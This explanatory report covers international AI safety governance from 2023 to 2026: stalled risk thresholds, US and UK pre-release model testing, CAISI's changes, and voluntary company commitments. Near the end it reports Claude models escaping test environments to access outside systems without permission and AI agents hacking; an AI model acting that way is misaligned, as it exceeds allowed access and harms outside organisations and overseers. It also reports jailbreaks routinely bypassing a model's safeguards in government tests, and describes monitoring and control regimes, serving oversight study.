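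Britain put more effort into companies' thresholds than into governments'. That November, its AI safety institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, held a conference at which developers reported on their safety frameworks. *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, a January 2025 piece from the Centre by Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, said the Paris summit should review progress on earlier commitments, namely the company frameworks, the International AI Safety Report and the network of institutes. It left out the governments' plan for thresholds. The think tank CFG mentioned that plan but asked countries only to "jointly take first steps" in Paris, which suggests that it knew of no existing proposal.

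Governments and companies did discuss thresholds for two hours near Paris, three days before the main summit began. The OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025) gives the programme of the session, which the OECD and the British institute held at an engineering school on 7 February. No US official was among the speakers, who came from the British institute, the EU's AI Office, Google DeepMind, Meta, a nuclear safety agency and several other organisations.

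Some participants argued that frontier models were too new, and too general in their uses, for anyone to estimate their risks as engineers do for aircraft. Others replied that nuclear power had also been new when people began discussing thresholds for it. The organisers' account, the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, ends with open questions, including what governments should do when a model crosses a threshold. The organisers wrote that the discussions in Paris had "started this urgent process", but under the Seoul timetable it should already have produced proposals.

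The main summit made no further progress on thresholds. According to RUSI, its organisers confined discussion of the International AI Safety Report to a back room, and companies presented their safety frameworks in hotels around the city. Transformer, an AI newsletter, had obtained the draft declaration. Its article *Leaked* quoted the Seoul plan on thresholds and noted that the French draft built on none of the earlier commitments. Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed the final version, but the United States and Britain did not, although Britain had done more than most to sustain the threshold plan. A British minister, Twycross (2025), later explained that her government had found too little "practical clarity" on global governance in the declaration. No government seems to have published a proposal for international thresholds before or during the summit.

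### Why no proposal appeared

Most critics blamed France, which renamed the event the AI Action Summit, invited more than 1,000 people and announced €109 billion of investment. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* describes banners in the main hall that read "AI Science, not Science Fiction", and CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* found that safety had almost disappeared from the official documents. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* criticized the summit for ignoring the commitments made in Seoul to develop "concrete risk thresholds". eTrade for all, however, praised the summit for moving the debate away from Bletchley's focus on risk. French priorities are enough to explain why the leaders did not discuss thresholds, but the ministers had wanted proposals before the summit, and France could not have stopped the other 26 countries from writing one.

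The American election has a similar weakness as an explanation. It probably did limit what the summit could agree on, since RUSI cites a report in the Times that the new administration had insisted the declaration leave out existential risk. But Biden's officials had more than five months between Seoul and the election, and another eleven weeks before they left office. They were still in charge when the network of institutes met in San Francisco and mentioned thresholds only as an example. When Trump took office, there was no international threshold, and apparently not even a draft of one.

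The science was immature. Experts in the OECD survey pointed to the limits of existing tests and the lack of reliable ways to estimate risk, and the arithmetic above shows that even a well-run trial would leave much room for dispute. This was a strong reason not to publish numerical thresholds in 2024, but a weaker reason to publish none at all, because several developers had already written their own capability thresholds, mostly in words, and CFG had suggested that governments also start with interim qualitative ones. Governments may have been more cautious because they would have had to defend a bad threshold in public, while a company can quietly revise its framework.

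The way the ministers set the task seems to me the least of these explanations in drama and the best in fit.

The ministers made no one in particular responsible for developing the threshold proposals. Their statement named no lead country or drafting group and set no format, so each of the 28 parties could reasonably expect another to begin. In the preceding paragraph, the ministers had backed the International AI Safety Report, which already had a chair, a panel of writers and a publication date. The report faced the same French hosts, the same election and much the same uncertain science, and it came out on time in January 2025. The comparison isn't perfect, because a summary of evidence binds nobody, whereas a threshold might one day stop an American company from releasing a product. Governments that badly wanted thresholds would also have written a firmer plan, so the weak wording was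 probably partly due to weak interest.

### Who sets thresholds now

Companies mostly set their own thresholds, and each chooses its own tests. Speakers at the OECD session noticed that developers had converged on similar subjects, namely chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models acting autonomously.

Lawmakers have mostly built on this arrangement. The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models has signatories define their own risk tiers, with oversight from the EU's AI Office. California's September 2025 frontier AI law requires the largest developers to publish their thresholds for catastrophic risk. It also quantifies the harm, which the summit texts never did, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers still decide which model capabilities would make that harm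 a serious possibility.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a threshold that many governments share. The act, which applies in 27 countries, places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. This threshold is simple and exact and has legal consequences, but computing power is only a rough proxy for dangerous capability. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed widely agreed that computing power alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable.

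National governments have said little about their own thresholds. In January 2026 a member of the British Parliament asked whether the government had defined a level of dangerous capability that would trigger action. Narayan (2026), a technology minister, named none in his reply, *Artificial Intelligence*. He explained that his department, which had announced the Seoul plan, does not set thresholds in other departments' fields, such as biological weapons. Those departments may have secret thresholds, but developers and foreign governments cannot use thresholds they don't know.

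Campaigners and some heads of government have since asked for much the same thing. In September 2025, according to a post published by the OECD, more than 200 prominent people signed an appeal for governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. A year later, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They wanted UN members to explore an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", but did not propose any thresholds. Nine of those countries had joined the Seoul plan. The United States, which had also joined the plan, did not sign the call, and neither did China.

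On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron, whose government had hosted the 2025 summit, brought leaders and AI executives together for a new declaration on safety. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), the signatories called the risks of frontier models "inherently global". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that six countries and ten companies signed, that the US Treasury Secretary took part without signing, and that the declaration contained no shared risk limits. In December Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) urged Britain to use its G20 presidency to secure agreement, including from the United States and China, on global guardrails against loss of control.

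## Government testing of frontier models

While the threshold plan stalled in 2024, American and British government scientists were testing frontier models before their public release. This testing was the closest the administration's AI diplomacy came to practical work on catastrophic risk, but it depended at every stage on the companies' consent.

### Setting up the tests

Vice President Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute in London on 1 November 2023. The Commerce Department put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency and so a sensible home for measuring what AI models could do. NIST isn't a regulator, and companies can usually choose whether to adopt the tests and technical standards it develops.

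The Commerce Department set up the institute under powers it had long held, according to *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next?*, an explainer from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. People often credit the institute instead to Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, as Goldman (2026) does in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*. Because the institute didn't depend on the order, it stayed open when Trump repealed the order on his first day in office. But it had no statute of its own to protect it. Members of both parties had sponsored bills to authorize it, and none became law before Biden left office, so the next commerce secretary was free to rename it and change its work.

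Congress gave the institute little money. A 2024 appropriations bill included up to $10 million to establish it, and Goldman reports that Congress approved up to $10 million in January 2026 to expand it. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, puts the institute's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and calls it "tiny".

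The institute's first foreign partner was its British counterpart. On 1 April 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, signed a memorandum on joint work. The two institutes planned to develop tests together, run at least one joint testing exercise on a publicly available model, and look into exchanging staff.

In June, within three months of the partnership's start, the British institute tested a near-final version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared its results with the US institute, according to the company's account in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Although Anthropic is an American company, the US institute had no access agreement with it at the time, so American officials were learning about the model from the British institute.

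The US AI Safety Institute arranged its own access to frontier models in August 2024, when it signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. It would receive "major new models" before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. It would also research how to evaluate and reduce risks with the companies, and work with the British institute to suggest safety improvements to them. Google, Meta and xAI had no such agreement with the US institute.

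A joint test before release then went roughly like this:

1. The company gave both institutes access to the unreleased model for a limited period.
2. Each institute ran its own tests, which the two had planned to complement each other.
3. The institutes gave the company their findings before the release date.
4. The company decided whether to change the model, delay it or release it.
5. The institutes published a report after the release.

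The agreements made no provision for public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The institutes published their findings voluntarily and could later stop without breaking any commitment.

### What the testers found

The two institutes first followed this procedure in full with an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* confirmed the joint test. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published their technical report on 19 November, four weeks after the release and a day before the network of institutes met in San Francisco.

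Government testers assessed the model in four areas: biology, cyber operations, software and AI development, and the strength of its safeguards. Some tests were questions with known answers, and another model usually graded the responses. In others the model worked as an agent, using software tools and taking one step after another until it finished a task or reached a limit. Scientists also watched the model work, and specialists tried to trick it into answering malicious requests.

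For comparison, the institutes ran the same tests on earlier models: the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. The scores below come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*.

| Test | Institute | Upgraded Sonnet | Best earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public cybersecurity challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% |
| Cyber tasks at "apprentice" level | UK | 36% | 29% |
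| Improving a machine-learning model (100% = best human improvement) | US | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% |

The upgraded model solved 13 of the 40 challenges in the American cyber test and the best earlier model solved 14, a difference well within the margin of error. The gaps in general reasoning and machine learning are larger, and suggest that the upgraded model is somewhat better than its predecessors at the kind of work AI developers do.

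In the US institute's biology tests, the model did about as well as the earlier models on multiple-choice questions about research tasks, and in most cases far worse than human experts. When the testers gave it bioinformatics software, which scientists use to analyse genetic and other biological data, its scores rose and sometimes passed those of the experts. Anyone trying to misuse a model could give it similar software, so testing the model alone can badly understate the danger. The British institute kept its biology findings private.

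The tests of safeguards had the clearest result. The US institute tried only publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and most of them worked. The British institute also used jailbreaks of its own and found that it could "routinely" get past the safeguards. Both institutes noted that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other companies' models.

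Anthropic released the model anyway, which was defensible. Weak safeguards are dangerous mainly when the model can do something dangerous, and the published biology scores gave little sign that this one could yet. But the result was also a warning that the same safeguards would not be enough for a more capable model.

The institutes tested OpenAI's o1 next and published the results in December (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The tests covered the same areas except safeguards. The model solved 18 of the US institute's 40 cyber challenges, four more than the best earlier model. Three of the 18 were cryptography problems that none of the comparison models had solved. In AI development, the US institute found almost no difference between o1 and the best comparison model.

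### What the institutes could not do

Neither institute could block or delay a release. If testers had found that a model gave real help with a biological weapon, they could have told the company, and presumably other parts of the government, but the company would still have decided whether to release it. The arrangement was voluntary, so a company could also have refused to hand over its next model. Biden's executive order required some developers to report their own safety tests, but it didn't let either institute stop a release.

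The institutes also had no agreed standard for deciding that a model was too dangerous. They compared each model with earlier ones, and NIST stressed that these comparisons were meant only to measure relative improvement. The Sonnet report shows that the model was better than its predecessors at some tasks, but not whether it was close to a level that should worry a government. The same tests could have been much more useful if governments had agreed on thresholds.

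The institutes also called their findings preliminary because they had worked in "a limited time period with finite resources". The Effective Altruism Forum post, written after the British test in June, argues that the British institute probably got only shallow access, without the techniques Anthropic used internally to stop a model refusing requests. Users have far more time than testers, and will later have better techniques, so they may eventually find abilities that the testers missed. The claim about access is a guess based on what Anthropic did not say, but a low score may still understate what a model can do, because it reflects only what testers managed to get out of it.

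The published tests also covered only some of the risks governments had raised. Neither report has a section on chemical weapons or loss of control, both of which ministers had described in Seoul, although the tests of models' skill at AI development are somewhat relevant to loss of control.

### The Seoul Statement of Intent and the network of institutes

The Seoul Statement of Intent, which leaders adopted along with the Seoul Declaration, was the main multilateral text on cooperation between the institutes, and it promised very little. The copy published by the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), doesn't mention frontier models, testing before release, or any weapon, attack or other catastrophic harm. In it, the leaders commend institutes that advance safety for "commercially and publicly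 available AI systems", which, read literally, excludes models that companies haven't yet released.

The leaders intended to make their testing methods more compatible, and they listed optional steps such as sharing information about models' capabilities and creating tests together. They also stated a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners" but gave no date or budget for it.

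Six months later the network existed. It succeeded where the threshold plan failed partly because the United States took charge of it. Raimondo announced in Seoul that her department would bring the institutes together in San Francisco. The network was also much easier to agree on, because no country had to restrain its companies to join.

The network's first members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In their mission statement, they described the network as a forum for technical experts and chose four areas of work: research, testing, common guidance, and the inclusion of countries at different stages of development. Their joint statement on risk assessment set out general qualities a good assessment should have, such as transparency and reproducibility.

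The first joint exercise had little to do with catastrophic risk and did not examine any dangerous capability. Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta had already released for anyone to download. They tested its general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and how often it made up facts when it should have relied on a text it had been given. They mainly wanted to learn how to run the same test in different countries and get comparable results. An institute would need to know this before it could trust another's findings on biological weapons.

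Governments and foundations also announced more than $11 million for research, but it was for work on synthetic content (AI-generated text, images, audio and video) rather than catastrophic risk. The risks of synthetic content include fraud, impersonation and sexual images made without the subject's consent. South Korea pledged $7.2 million over four years. The United States put up $3.8 million through USAID, its foreign aid agency, to help partner countries use AI safely, and only part of that was for research on synthetic content. The Trump administration began dismantling USAID two months after the announcement.

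The US institute started one other project in San Francisco that dealt directly with catastrophic risk, a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). Its members were all American and included experts from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and other agencies.

| Work in 2024 | Who did it | Subject | Catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 | US and UK | Biology, cyber, AI development; safeguards for Sonnet | Yes |
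| TRAINS taskforce | US agencies | Weapons, cyber and other security risks | Yes |
| Joint statement on risk assessment | Network | How to assess risks of advanced AI | Partly |
| First joint exercise | Network | Knowledge, languages, made-up facts | No, but useful practice |
| Research funding | Governments and foundations | Synthetic content, aid to partner countries | No |

Most of the work on catastrophic risk was done through the US institute, its agreements with two companies and its partnership with Britain. The network came later and worked mostly on other issues. The United States would probably have tested models without the Seoul statement, since it had announced its institute six months earlier. The British partnership made more difference than the statement because it gave American officials results they couldn't yet get another way.

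### From safety institute to CAISI

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*, its mission, which had been to advance the science of AI safety, became to "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation". In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration still told CAISI to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks. The United States also stayed in the network, which was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

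Testing before release continued and spread to more companies. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said the agreements built on earlier partnerships, which officials had renegotiated to fit the commerce secretary's directions and the action plan. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. The companies could also have their models tested in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). Classified testing lets officials use secret information about weapons or hacking, but it makes the results harder to publish.

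Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing commercial models. Biden had given the institute much the same role in an October 2024 national security memorandum.

The Trump administration's interest grew in spring 2026 because of Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit security flaws in software. Goldman reported that Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said on television that future models should be "proven safe" before release, "just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration can refuse to approve a drug, so Hassett was describing a far stronger system than any Biden's institute had run.

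### Testing before release under the 2026 order

The order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 was much milder than Hassett's comparison suggested. Both the signed text and an earlier draft from May ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the final order allows up to 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

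*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) sets out how the arrangement should work. Security agencies develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can let the government examine the model for up to 30 days before it goes to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

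This gives the United States a threshold of a kind, which the Seoul ministers never managed to set. However, it is secret and covers only cyber capabilities, not biological weapons or loss of control. A model that crosses it becomes eligible for a voluntary review, but its developer doesn't have to add safeguards or delay the release. The order gives the leading roles to the Treasury and the security agencies, and NIST, which houses CAISI, is just one of the bodies they consult.

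Putting the NSA in charge makes some sense, since it knows more about advanced hacking than NIST does. But its director both sets the standard and judges which models meet it, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that no outsider can catch mistakes. The federation proposes bringing in federally funded research centres as independent assessors. The Congressional Research Service also warned that a major developer might decline to take part, that officials might define covered models too narrowly, or that the review might be too short to find the risks.

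Officials finished the detailed framework by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. They briefed selected companies on 4 August, and Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) describes the contents based on accounts from people familiar with the briefings. The framework applies only to closed models, whose developers keep control of the files needed to run them. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" capability or a national security risk. During the 30 days, the government must store the model securely, limit which employees can use it and log their access. Officials from several agencies take part in the review and encouraged companies to submit near-final models.

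Leaving out open models is hard to justify on safety grounds. A company can withdraw a closed model or strengthen its safeguards after release, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, so testing before release is more valuable for an open model than for a closed one of the same capability. The exclusion does reflect the fact that the most capable models are currently closed, and it spares open developers a review that some could not easily afford.

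The framework may have changed little for the largest companies. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that people expected it to mirror evaluations already under way. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Later that month, Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a separate voluntary accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, checks by an outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. The auditors are to be independent of the companies but would not be government testers.

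The government has used compulsion at least once, when the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Service treats this as separate from the June order, which created no power to require a suspension. American officials can evidently stop a model in some circumstances, although the people who test models have no power to do so.

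The testing centre has had an unsettled year. In April the administration hired a director, Collin Burns, and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST became acting director. The centre also got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. In November the Associated Press said the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

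Critics quoted by ABC News fear that political appointees could alter or hide findings to please the industry, while others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The critics' fear is hard to dismiss while the results are secret. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems. In 2024 anyone could read that most of the US institute's jailbreaks had worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A similar finding about a newer model might now reach only the model's developer and a few officials.

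The centre still publishes guidance. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft on evaluating "uplift", how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it.

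## Company pledges promoted through diplomacy

Government testers needed the companies' consent, and nearly every rule about what a company should do with a dangerous model was also voluntary. Between July 2023 and May 2024, leading developers agreed to three sets of voluntary promises. The Biden administration obtained the first set in Washington and helped turn it into a G7 code of conduct three months later. Britain and South Korea then reused much of the text at the Seoul summit. There the companies also promised to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep below a limit, a promise no government had made.

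### The White House commitments

Seven AI companies accepted the first commitments in July 2023, and eight more joined that September. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight pledges, of which the first mattered most for catastrophic risk. The companies promised to "red-team" major new models, which means having people attack a model deliberately to find out what harm it could do. They would use outside experts as well as their own staff, and give significant attention to five subjects:

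- how a model could make it easier to develop, acquire or use biological, chemical or radiological weapons
- how it could help someone find and exploit flaws in software
- what it could do when connected to other systems, including physical ones
- whether it could copy itself
- societal risks such as bias and discrimination

The governments at Bletchley, more than three months later, were much less specific about the dangers.

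The companies also promised to protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Each company would give access only to employees whose jobs required it and run a programme to detect insider threats. The pledge still allowed companies such as Meta to publish their models' weights.

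Four of the eight pledges come under the heading "Trust". They include labelling AI-generated images and sound, research on bias and privacy, and using AI against cancer and climate change, though one also requires companies to publish their safety evaluations. The mixture resembles the "full spectrum" of risk that Vice President Harris described in London a few months later.

The pledges on particular models applied only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the White House gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of models already released. The pledges therefore covered no model that the public could use on the day of the announcement. If "current" meant July 2023, they would cover any model a company built that was better than GPT-4. If the frontier moved with the industry, a company that always released the second-best model would never have to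 test one. The list of 2023 models favours the first, stricter reading, but a company could find some support for the second.

The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues took effect. Congress has enacted none, so by their own terms the commitments survived the change of president in January 2025. The White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, similarly called them a valuable first step that had to lead to binding rules in the center's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

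### The G7 code of conduct

American officials planned from the start to take the commitments abroad. In the same document, the White House promised to work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct". A fact sheet carried by HSToday, a homeland security news site, lists 20 countries the administration had already consulted, including Britain, Japan, India, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates, but not China. The administration wanted the commitments to complement the British summit and the Hiroshima Process, the G7's AI talks, which Japan led that year.

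The G7 released its code on 30 October 2023. The US government's *U.S. Leads Global Efforts in AI Governance and Trust* said that, through the Hiroshima Process, the United States had "internationalized and expanded on" the voluntary commitments companies made to the White House that July. *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, by Inflection AI, which had signed those commitments, likewise described the code as building on them so that they would operate "not just in the US but globally".

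The wording of the two texts is better evidence. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (2023) repeats the American concern that models could "lower barriers to entry" for making weapons. Its passage on cyberattacks has the same caveat as the White House text, "bearing in mind that such capabilities could also have useful defensive applications". Both texts also describe self-replication as models making "copies of themselves".

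The code also improves the list of dangers by adding nuclear weapons, the use of models by non-state actors, interference with critical infrastructure, and models that train other models. It covers an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting up to "an entire city", which is closer to a definition of catastrophe than anything in the summit declarations.

The G7 code's instructions are looser, however. The White House text lists what named companies "commit" to do. In the G7 code, governments mostly "call on" organisations to act, or write that they "should", and these organisations may be universities or public bodies as well as companies. Developers are to attend to the listed dangers "as appropriate", and each country may apply the code in its own way. One sentence, which resembles a ban, advises organisations not to develop or deploy systems in ways that pose "substantial risks to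 safety, security and human rights". But the code does not specify how large a risk must be to count as substantial, or who decides.

The leaders' own part was small. In their statement, the G7 (2023) leaders "welcome" the code, a verb that the Toronto rules never count as a commitment. The governments made one promise in the code, to develop proposals for monitoring tools with the OECD and others. They kept it, and the OECD opened a reporting scheme in February 2025 and published the first reports, from about twenty organisations, that April. The organisations describe their own practices in these reports, and the OECD does not inspect them, so the scheme makes companies easier to compare but does not establish whether their accounts are true.

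### What sixteen companies promised at Seoul

Britain and South Korea, the hosts of the Seoul summit, obtained the third set of promises, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported. The United States was not a sponsor, although nine of the sixteen companies were American. Its main contribution was the text of the earlier White House pledges. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies affirm eight "current best practices" in one long sentence, which lists the eight White House pledges in the same order and mostly in the same words.

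Nine of the companies had already made those pledges in Washington. The other seven included xAI, Samsung, the French company Mistral and China's Zhipu, so diplomacy extended the American text to companies the White House had not reached. Persuading a Chinese developer to accept it was an achievement, because China had not been consulted on the original and did not join the Seoul ministers' statement.

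The drafters changed the eight pledges in a few places. They cut the references to bias and privacy from the pledge on research, which shifted the text towards severe risks. But they also replaced the list of dangers that red-teamers should examine with the phrase "severe and novel threats". As a result, the Seoul commitments, which require the most of companies on catastrophic risk, do not mention any weapon or type of attack.

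| | White House, July 2023 | G7 code, October 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Biological, chemical, radiological | The same, and nuclear | Not named |
| Cyberattacks | Help with finding and exploiting flaws | The same | Not named |
| Self-replication | Named | Named, with models that train other models | Not named |
| Model weights | Restricted access, secure storage, insider-threat programme | Similar, and also algorithms, servers and data | Repeated briefly |
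| Thresholds | None | None | Each company sets its own |
| Holding back a model | No promise | General advice against "substantial risks" | Promise not to develop or deploy |
| Public reporting | Safety tests and limits of major new models | Similar | The same, and a safety framework by the Paris summit |

Under the new promises, a company first sets thresholds at which the severe risks of a model would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. It assesses the model before release and, as appropriate, before and during training, and it monitors how close the model is to a threshold. If the risk is too high, the company adds safeguards and may continue only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold. "In the extreme", the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards would keep the risk below the threshold.

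The companies promised more than any government had. At the same summit, ministers planned only to develop proposals for thresholds of their own, and they never published any. The companies also accepted a firmer deadline, with each agreeing to publish a safety framework by the summit in France.

The companies went further than the governments, which is understandable because they had direct access to the models and some had already written thresholds for their own use. President Biden had no statute that let him make a company stop. A promise also binds a company less than a law does, because the company can change it. In the Seoul text, the companies wrote that their approaches "may evolve" and promised only to explain any changes in public.

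For example, a company might decide that it would be intolerable for a model to give untrained people substantial help with a biological weapon. If its next model crossed that threshold in tests, and users could get around every safeguard the company tried, the Seoul commitments would bar the company from releasing it. But the company itself sets the threshold, runs the tests and judges the safeguards. It could also publish a new framework with a higher threshold and a brief explanation of the change. A government that disagreed would have no right of appeal.

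The commitments placed two checks on this freedom. First, companies were to define their thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate", and explain how they had chosen them. Second, the thresholds were supposed to align with relevant international agreements to which the company's home government was a party. Since governments did not agree on any thresholds for frontier AI, companies had little to align with. The US AI Safety Institute could advise two of the nine American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, through the access agreements it signed with them.

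### Which promises the companies kept

Every study of compliance is limited because outsiders can rarely check how well a company guards its model weights, though they can easily check whether it has published a document. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies against a detailed rubric, using only what the companies had disclosed. The average score was just over half of the available points, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent. For model weight security, the average was only 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero.

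The eleven companies that scored zero had given the public no usable evidence on one of the promises most relevant to catastrophic risk, two years after the first of them made it. They may still have protected their model weights, since firms have commercial reasons to guard them and security reasons to keep the details quiet. But they could have described their protections in general terms or let an outside expert examine them in confidence.

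The Seoul deadline was easier to check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies in March 2025, the month after the Paris summit. Ten of them were among the original sixteen signatories, and one of the ten, xAI, had published only a draft. The UK government had added more companies to its official list of signatories by 7 February 2025, three days before the main summit.

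Ten of the sixteen companies published frameworks, a fair result for a promise that nobody could enforce, but some leading companies had little left to do. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind released its own a few days before the Seoul summit. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs only in February 2025, so the deadline probably had more effect on them.

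Companies can still weaken their frameworks after publishing them. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company said it would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed and would announce the adjustment publicly. This reasoning is understandable, because holding back one model does less good if a rival's equally dangerous model is already available. However, it makes one company's restraint depend partly on its least careful competitor, a problem that a common promise was supposed to solve. The revision also seems compatible with the Seoul text, which requires companies to explain changes but does not forbid them.

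At least one company has held back a model. Rugaber and colleagues report that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September 2026, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that pacing its progress "includes sometimes not training a model".

The Seoul commitments call for decisions of this kind, but they may not have caused this one. OpenAI was also under public pressure over hacking by its own AI agents.

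### The Joint Commitment of 2026

On 29 September 2026, the day after OpenAI's decision, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) signed a two-page accord at the White House. It is called both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

The 2026 accord followed several incidents in which AI models broke into other organisations' computers. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed outside systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar failures. The White House commitments of 2023 addressed dangers that companies expected, while the 2026 signatories were also responding to things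 their models had done.

The accord asks each company for four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensure that the model does not hack or access systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
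4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It created no new regulatory requirements, and officials announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The signatories accepted that it might "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, although Duball notes that Trump continued to oppose federal legislation. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, but left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can sometimes treat a company's broken public promise as a deception of consumers.

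The accord originally had no dates, but in December the companies agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force, chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. It is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says only that each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the end of January.

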